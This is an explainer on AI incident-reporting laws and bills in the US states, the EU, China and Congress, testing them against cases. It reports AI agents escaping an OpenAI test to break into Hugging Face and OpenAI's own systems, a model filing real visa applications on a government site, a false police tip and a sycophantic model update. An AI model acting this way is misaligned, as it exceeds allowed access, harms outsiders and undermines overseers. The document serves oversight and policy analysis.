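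A surgical stapler or an aircraft type stays in use for years, so a report that takes a month can still protect the next patient or passenger. But a 30-day report on the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users would have arrived weeks after the company withdrew the update. The report would also need to record the exact model and system prompt, or nobody could reproduce the fault. Details of the company's process, such as its lack of any test for flattery, would stay useful longer than the faulty answer, because such a gap can persist through many changes of model.

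## What current incident-reporting laws require

No American federal law generally requires an AI company to report dangerous behaviour by its models. Merken and Scarcella describe two older duties that could apply to some events. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and the behaviour was not material to investors.

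California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents. Their deadlines range from one to fifteen days. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because companies don't have to report events that fall outside the definition.

### Three similar state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The New York Legislature copied much of its wording in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as did the Illinois General Assembly in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, according to two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois's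 governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that it happened | 72 hours after reasonably believing that it happened |
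| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
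| First official summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

All three laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only the computing power a company itself uses counts, so a start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model would usually fall outside the definition, even though it is the one with the users. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update these definitions, beginning by 1 January 2027.

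Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the law's fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for hiding a first incident, $1 million, is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the attorney general had a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The company would probably lose more money from bad publicity than from the fine.

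California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. A company could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until it finished investigating. That argument would be harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the deadline runs from when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Anthropic, for example, had found its first three break-ins by 24 July 2026 and published its account on 30 July. If the break-ins had qualified as incidents, a report filed on 30 July would have come before California's deadline but three days after New York's.

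### What a report contains and who can read it

A state report can be short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The official forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, list earlier warnings or describe what it will change. If it learns more later, it may amend its report but doesn't have to.

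*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions about the Hugging Face breach that such a report would leave open: how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI had seen similar incidents in May and June but did not publish this until late August. None of the three laws would clearly have required it to do so sooner.

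New York can fix part of this without passing another law, because its new office has the authority to write rules that require additional reporting, including on what happened after an incident. SB 53 and SB 315 do not give their agencies comparable authority.

The reports are confidential. All three states exempt them from public-records laws, though agencies may pass them to other parts of government. The public will see, at most, yearly summaries that combine the reports and remove companies' names.

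Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about unreleased models, which are often the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. But Arnold and Llerena point out that if the law requires companies to report assessments without setting a minimum, companies have a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. They also object to limits on sharing the summaries, because the federal government is usually better placed than a state to act on a national security risk. California's law expressly lets officials pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but it does not mention these summaries.

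### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
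4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" has the same threshold as in SB 53's whistleblower rules (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident). But the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

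The first three classes require actual harm. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider version of the first class that includes property damage, but its reporting rules do not. Only the fourth class covers near misses, and only when they meet all of several conditions.

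The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already fit one of the four classes. A company that finds a user planning a suicide or a school shooting has no duty to alert anyone under this rule.

Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's original definition of an incident was tied to a "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The earlier bill also covered some events that were only evidence of a higher risk of such harm, including a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted that description much better than it fits the final law.

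### Two separate duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". It covers an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition leaves out near misses, as does most of the American one.

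Article 73 of the Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. This duty has little practical effect so far because amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system unless its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists.

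Article 55, which is more relevant to ChatGPT and its rivals, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, compared with $1 million in California.

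Article 55 itself contains no number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, fills that gap. A company that signs it agrees to send a first report within:

- two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
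- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, and for the other kinds of serious incident.

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code calls for the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses, which is far more than the American states require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. It still has the legal duty under Article 55 but has not agreed to these deadlines.

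### China and countries without a frontier developer

China has no close equivalent of the American or European definitions. Its reporting duties come from rules on online content and cybersecurity. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that finds its public chatbot producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The company must also report anyone who uses the chatbot for illegal activities. Separate rules from November 2025 require most network operators to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour.

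China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but the rules serve a different purpose. Illegal content in China includes much political speech, so a company may have to report a chatbot for criticising the government. The content rule would not cover a chatbot that flatters a lonely user, because such flattery is not illegal.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own but still matter as markets or regulators. As of 30 July 2026, it records 27 operative provisions on incident reporting and 78 cases where the researchers confirmed that a provision did not exist. These are counts of provisions, so a jurisdiction can appear several times.

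Most existing duties use reporting channels that governments built for other purposes, and they apply to companies that use AI rather than those that train it. A bank might have to tell its regulator about a chatbot failure, for example, while the American company that trained the model would not have to report it in the bank's country. Many of the rules are also only guidance. Across the four areas the survey covers, which include risk assessment and prohibitions as well as incident reporting, only 22% of provisions are in binding law.

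### Five events tested against the laws

The table applies these laws to five events described earlier, as if every law had been in force at the time and covered the company. The three states are in one column because they use the same definition.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Article 73 (high-risk systems) | EU Article 55 and the Code (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
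| GPT-4o's flattery update, April 2025 | No | No | No, unless it led to serious harm |
| Grok's prompt change, May 2025 | No | No | Probably not |
| A user's suicide after long chatbot use | Probably not | No, for a general chatbot | Probably, if evidence links the model to the death: 10 days |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | No | No | Unclear: 15 days if covered |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Unclear; a California official said no | No | Probably, under the Code: 5 days |

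The first four events all involved a chatbot that the public was using. The state laws would probably not have required a report on any of them, because those laws are aimed at catastrophes and none of these events was one. The EU's reporting duty for the most capable models covers more, but it applies only when someone is seriously harmed and the company knows about it.

**GPT-4o's flattery update.** The state laws may not cover GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model, and outside estimates put it below the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. The update would not have been reportable even if the laws did cover GPT-4o. The model flattered users because OpenAI's training had rewarded flattery, so it was not deceiving its developer. OpenAI was also able to withdraw the update within days, and no one has shown that it injured a particular person.

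A serious mental-health crisis that the update helped to cause could count under Article 55, but a slight worsening in the judgement of millions of people would not. Flattery mostly causes harms that are each too small to report, and Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act that found no way to add up related incidents of this size.

**Grok's prompt change.** Someone at xAI changed the live chatbot's instructions without approval. The first American class covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights, so it does not include this change. Nobody was physically hurt, and Grok was following its instructions. In Europe, a regulator could try to argue that false claims about a "white genocide" breached duties that protect fundamental rights, but the link is weak. None of these laws makes a failure of change control reportable in itself, however many people use the product.

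**A user's suicide** is a closer case. A single death can fall into the third American class if it resulted from a "loss of control", which the laws don't define. A family could argue that a company has lost control of a chatbot that discusses suicide methods against the company's own rules. The company would reply that it could have changed the chatbot or switched it off at any time. The company would probably win, because its reading is closer to how AI researchers use the term.

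The EU's definition does not require a loss of control, and it includes deaths to which a model contributed indirectly. Under the Code, a company with good reason to think its chatbot contributed to a death would probably have to report it within ten days. The report could still come long after the death. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. If OpenAI first learned of his death from the lawsuit, a report ten days later would have come more than four months after he died. It is also unclear whether the European reporting duty covers a death in California.

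Grok's sexualised images caused distress and violated people's privacy, but the American definition of a reportable incident requires bodily injury, mass casualties, enormous property damage or a deceptive model. Its list of crimes does not include making sexual images of children. The laws also cover only models designed for general use, so the software that made the images may not count as a frontier model. The federal duty to report images of child sexual abuse would have covered at least some of the worst images that xAI found. That duty applies to individual images, so it would not have required xAI to explain why Grok kept producing them.

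The images could count under Article 55 as serious harm to mental health or as a breach of fundamental rights. The main doubt is again whether the image generator, or the larger Grok system around it, was a model with systemic risk.

**The Hugging Face breach.** Arnold and Llerena examined this one closely. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three classes. They divide the fourth class into three questions:

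- Did the models deceive OpenAI to get around its controls? Perhaps. They bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to try to pass OpenAI's test. But they may simply have used every means available, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- Did this happen outside a test designed to provoke it? Arguably yes. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack targets in a closed environment, and the test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company.
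- Did it show a materially higher catastrophic risk? This is the hardest condition to meet, because an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm is a long way from mass deaths.

They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Some evidence points the other way on the last question. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED, and hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August said that agents had also broken into the company's own systems. This strengthens the case that they subverted its controls but does not settle whether they were being deceptive.

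Before that report came out, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His office may have been relying on OpenAI's early, incomplete account. Similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

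This illustrates what Arnold and Llerena see as the main flaw in the definition. A company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much an event raises the risk of a catastrophe, until someone investigates. The law makes reporting depend on the answers, but officials need the report to find them out.

In Europe, the breach fits the Code's cyberattack category fairly well. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The models involved included an unreleased one, and it is unclear how the reporting duty applies to it. Any report OpenAI sent would be confidential.

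### Reports filed so far

California's reporting system has been running for less than a year. Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The state must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It has not published a count of either, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have filed any.

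The first official summary is due to reach the state legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may reveal little, because the state has to anonymise the information and so few companies train models of this size that even a brief description could identify one. A summary with no incidents could mean that the year was safe, that companies failed to report, or that hardly anything meets the definition of an incident.

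California is already considering changes. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 18 November, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and letting officials order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Until the legislature acts on those recommendations, an event like the Hugging Face breach can happen again there without the company having a clear duty to report it.

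## The arguments over wider mandatory reporting

Two bills in Congress would require AI companies to report some dangerous behaviour by their models even if nobody was hurt. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with four cosponsors from both parties. They took it from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released in June.

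A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still an outline in late November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require frontier labs to report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states adopt stronger rules.

| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 7 days after the company knows or reasonably believes that the event happened | 72 hours after it learns enough to form a reasonable belief |
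| Events without harm | Yes, including some near misses and dangerous capabilities | Yes, for three of the four classes of incident |
| Who must report | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who sees the report | Commerce, which must inform ten congressional leaders | Commerce, and any state attorney general who opts in |
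| Use in court against the company | Barred, with exceptions | No special rule |
| State reporting laws | Mostly left alone | Overridden |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

### Compulsory, voluntary or both

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where AI labs could report accidents, security breaches and other hazards to the federal government. A voluntary system can cover information that would be hard to define in a law, and engineers can use it without first working out whether the law requires them to report.

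People who prefer this approach worry that if reporting is compulsory, the government could get more reports but learn less from them. If a company can be fined for each day a report is late or wrong, its lawyers will probably write the report and include little beyond what the statute demands. Staff may also become reluctant to put their doubts in writing. Moran's bill is meant to limit these problems by accepting incomplete first reports and letting companies add facts later.

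CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues for combining several kinds of incident reporting because each has gaps. Companies would have to report defined incidents to an independent body and could voluntarily report any others. The public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own channel for reporting incidents. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

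CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate the causes of serious AI incidents, as transport safety boards do after crashes. Neither House bill would create one. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would let a Commerce official order a new outside assessment of one of the largest developers after an incident.

AI companies already have some voluntary arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they had put the agreement into practice. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties for companies that break its commitments.

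Voluntary disclosure sometimes works. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, though no federal statute requires it. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

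A legal deadline for reporting would not make companies detect incidents sooner. Hoefer also recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Both House bills would have allowed most of that delay, because their deadlines run from when the company learns of the event. A company that monitors its models badly could go months without reporting an incident and still comply with either bill.

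The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for incidents that outsiders cannot discover, since most of the companies' past disclosures concerned events that others already knew about or were likely to learn of. The Senate's duty-of-care proposal would not be enough by itself to uncover such incidents, because the commerce secretary would need some reason to ask a company for evidence.

### Harm only, or near misses too

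Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed in one accident. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, also recommends extending reporting to near misses, and Wei and Heim include them in their working definition of an incident.

In October 2026, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance that covers more than harmful events. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator had set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Events in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving don't count as control incidents.

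The visa applications look like a control incident under this definition, although the State Department processed none of them. A company could apply it more easily than the state laws' test for deception by a model, because establishing that an agent left its test environment is usually easier than estimating how close it came to killing anyone.

The main objection to wider reporting is that regulators would receive many trivial reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* gives the example of an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The agent exceeded its instructions, but the incident was too minor to need a federal official's attention. One supporter of a federal database quoted in the article would make reporting mandatory for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass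 destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures.

Moran's bill would make a near miss reportable only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or a third party. This would keep the number of reports down. But a company would not have to report a near miss in which its safeguards barely held, and it could often avoid reporting others by claiming that its safeguards had prevented the harm.

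The FRONTIER Act keeps the four classes of critical safety incident from the state laws but does not require death or injury for two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

These changes could have mattered in the Hugging Face case. Moran's list includes a model gaining unauthorised access to systems. If his bill had covered the model involved, OpenAI might have had to file a report by about 2 June, a week after its staff saw agents on the internet. The agents began to break into Hugging Face more than five weeks after that date. OpenAI could have invoked the bill's exception for behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but the exception doesn't apply if the behaviour indicates what the model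 would do in real use.

### What a lower threshold costs

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator covers every large chatbot company. Its staff take two hours to read a report and another 40 to follow up one worth acting on, and each person works 1,600 hours a year.

| What companies must report | Reports a year | Worth acting on | Share worth acting on | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
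| Deaths and serious injuries | 200 | 100 | 50% | 3 |
| Those, plus lesser injuries | 2,200 | 400 | 18% | 13 |
| All of those, plus near misses | 42,200 | 1,200 | 3% | 83 |

Adding near misses triples the number of useful reports but requires more than six times the staff. If the office still had only 13 people, reading the reports would take about four times their available hours, even without any follow-up. They could easily catch fewer serious problems than under the narrower rule.

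Staff don't have to read every report, though, because near misses often repeat. Suppose the 800 useful near-miss reports come from 40 underlying faults, each reported 20 times. If they read a random tenth of the near misses, the chance of missing a particular fault is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so they would expect to find 35 of the 40 faults. This would take about seven extra people instead of 70.

Sampling reports would usually miss a fault that appeared in only one of them, so it suits common chatbot failures, such as encouraging people to stop taking medicine. A regulator worried about a model escaping its developer's control would need to read every report of such an escape.

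### Frontier developers, or every chatbot with a large audience

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for focusing on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models rather than on start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. These companies have the staff and records to investigate what went wrong, and a fault in one of their models can spread to every product built on it. A new government office could also deal more easily with a few companies than with hundreds.

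Some researchers would focus reporting on national security. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) places frontier AI among "security-critical" sectors, along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-sciences research. It calls for a legally mandated system covering AI after release.

However, a companion app built on another company's model could fall outside both House bills, as it can fall outside the state laws, even if it had millions of teenage users. Moran's bill covers a company that substantially modifies a model's weights if Commerce decides that the change pushes the model over a risk threshold. A company that only writes a new system prompt would not be covered.

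Extending mandatory reporting to more companies would achieve little unless Congress also covered more kinds of incident. OpenAI and xAI both train very large models, but neither bill would clearly have required a report on ChatGPT's flattery or on the unapproved edit to Grok's prompt. Moran's bill would let Commerce add categories, but only for serious harm to national security or public safety. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit reports, but its definition of an incident would exclude most of what a worried parent might want to report.

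Advocates of AI regulation have also mostly put catastrophes first. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of allies, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits to address risks from advanced AI. Their letter mentions chatbot safety for children only among other measures that deserve attention.

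Daniel Ho of Stanford has argued for a system closer to the reporting of side effects from medicines. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he wants lawmakers to combine tests before release with adverse-event reporting, so that the government and the public can learn about the technology as it changes. This approach would suit chatbots with large audiences better than a reporting rule that covers only a list of catastrophes.

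A rule based on audience, with a threshold of, say, 10 million users, would also cover translation tools and customer-service bots that rarely hurt anyone. A start-up whose app suddenly became popular might have no system for finding incidents. Lawmakers could deal with much of this by also limiting the rule to certain types of product and giving companies some months to prepare after they cross the threshold. Reports of single events would still miss small harms to many people. To detect those, a regulator would need regular figures on each version of a chatbot.

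### Secret reports or public ones

An incident report can describe an unfixed security hole, so even people who want more openness have reason to keep some details secret for a while. Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to admit that its staff ignored a warning. But if only the government reads the report, outsiders can't tell whether the company described the incident honestly or whether officials acted on it.

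Moran's bill exempts reports from public-records laws but requires the Commerce Department to inform ten named congressional leaders, including those of the minority party in each chamber. The department must do so within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing, and within 30 days otherwise. This would make it hard for an administration friendly to a company to conceal a report entirely, though the ten leaders may know little about AI and might not be able to discuss the report in public.

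The FRONTIER Act would restrict each report to officials with a specific need to know. Once a year, Commerce would send Congress and the president anonymous, combined information about the incidents it had reviewed. The bill expressly exempts some outside assessments from public-records requests, but not incident reports. Journalists might therefore be able to obtain parts of the reports, unless a general exception applied, such as the one for confidential business information.

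Hoefer lists groups outside the regulator that could use a record of incidents. Evaluators could test for behaviour that has actually happened, standards bodies could see which precautions work, and insurers could learn which controls reduce risk. All of them need more detail than a yearly total provides. The surgical stapler malfunctions that stayed out of the FDA's public database are a warning about the harm secrecy can do.

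A regulator could keep a report secret while the company fixed the fault and then publish a version without security details or users' private conversations. This would weaken the promise of secrecy, since a company would know its mistakes would eventually become public. But the public could then compare the company's own post-mortem with what it had told the government.

### Whether a report can be evidence

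A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that someone suing or prosecuting the company would want to establish exactly these facts.

Moran's bill therefore bars a company's report, and anything the company wrote solely to prepare it, from being used against the company in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. People who sue can still use facts they obtain independently, such as from server logs or emails that existed anyway. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot bypassed a safeguard, and a family then sues over a death. The family could demand the original chat records but could not show the jury the company's report of why the safeguard failed.

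This arrangement is reasonable if the underlying evidence survives and a court can obtain it. But a company's lawyers could try to put all the frank analysis into documents they describe as preparation for the report. The word "solely" limits this tactic, because an analysis that engineers also used to repair the product would not qualify. Courts would still have to settle many disputes about which documents qualify.

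The bill's protection against the government is harder to justify. No federal, state or local government could use the reported information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. A regulator that learned of a consumer fraud from a report might have to find the same facts elsewhere before it could act. A company could even report early in the hope of making a later case against it more difficult.

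The FRONTIER Act has no comparable rule for incident reports, so the ordinary rules of evidence would apply. A court would not necessarily admit every report, but a cautious lawyer would prepare for it to do so. State attorneys general could also receive the reports and sue a company for breaking the Act's reporting rules. This would make concealment riskier but give companies more reason to disclose as little as they can.

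Congress could protect a company's explanation of an incident from use in court while leaving courts access to the facts, such as the date, the model's version, the number of users affected and the records of what happened. Many doctors say such protection would make them more willing to report, and it could make engineers more candid without making it much harder for a victim to sue.

### State rules or federal ones

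The strongest argument for a single federal rule is that AI companies serve the whole country, and an incident that threatens national security is hard for a state agency to handle. From January 2027, a company could have to report one event to three states under two different deadlines. If more states add their own forms and definitions, staff could spend the first days of an emergency filling in forms.

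Preemption was the most disputed part of the June draft. It would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

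In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption to outside audits, incident reporting and companies' disclosures about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. The new version has no expiry date. It does not preempt general laws, such as negligence, or state laws that protect minors from harm by AI.

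In return, the federal duty would be much stronger than the state duties it replaced. A company that hid an incident for 60 days could owe up to $60 million under the FRONTIER Act, while California's maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million per violation. The federal duty would also cover several events that the states leave out.

But states would lose the power to go further. The FRONTIER Act requires reports only on frontier models and only for its four classes of incident, while its preemption clause uses the much broader phrase "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state could probably still require reports about chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. It is less clear whether a state could require reports about chatbots that encourage adults to do so, because the bill lets states regulate companies that deploy AI but limits what they can ask of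 companies that develop it, and OpenAI does both.

The bill might also leave a gap of up to six months in which states could not enforce their reporting laws and the federal system did not yet exist. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set up a way to receive reports, but the preemption clause has no such delay. The clause refers to "new" obligations, so a state could argue that its existing law survived, though the sponsors' summary suggests they intended otherwise.

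Jacobs and her colleagues propose a federal minimum that states can exceed, and Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want the same. The idea has some Republican support. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, a sponsor of the SAFE AI outline, wants her state to be able to set its own safeguards. A federal minimum would not by itself end duplicate reporting, but a company could file one federal report that Commerce passed on to any state that wanted it. The FRONTIER Act already provides for most of this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, so reducing paperwork is a weak reason for preemption.

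### What AI companies have asked for

In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI calls for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a rule tying government purchases to safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these measures depend on test methods and other tools that nobody has yet developed. The objection is weaker for incident reporting, because a company can describe what its model did without an agreed way to measure the risk. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company once opposed.

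In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against an advanced model only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) quotes critics who say the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar limit. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and no other federal official, including the president, could otherwise restrict a model on that ground.

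A company can reasonably ask for strict limits on the government's emergency power to shut down a model, but this does not justify a narrow duty to report incidents. If the government wrongly stops a model, millions of people may lose a service they rely on, whereas an unnecessary report takes some staff time. Officials also need reports of smaller incidents to recognise an imminent catastrophe.

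### The position in December 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. In November, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts to comment on its text. Unless Congress acts in the next few weeks, members will have to reintroduce the bills in January, when control of Congress changes.

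Proposals with sponsors from both parties are more likely to return in a similar form. All the proposals for a general duty would require at least some reporting and would start with the most advanced models, so those points may survive the change. Preemption is less likely to survive, because Democrats will have more influence over the next version and their commission on AI opposed the June draft, though several Democrats sponsored the narrower July bill.

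In the meantime, federal agencies have their voluntary guidance, and Michael's incident-reporting process could give companies a single place to send information. If Congress overrides New York's and Illinois's reporting duties after they start in January, it will have some evidence of how companies respond to a 72-hour deadline.
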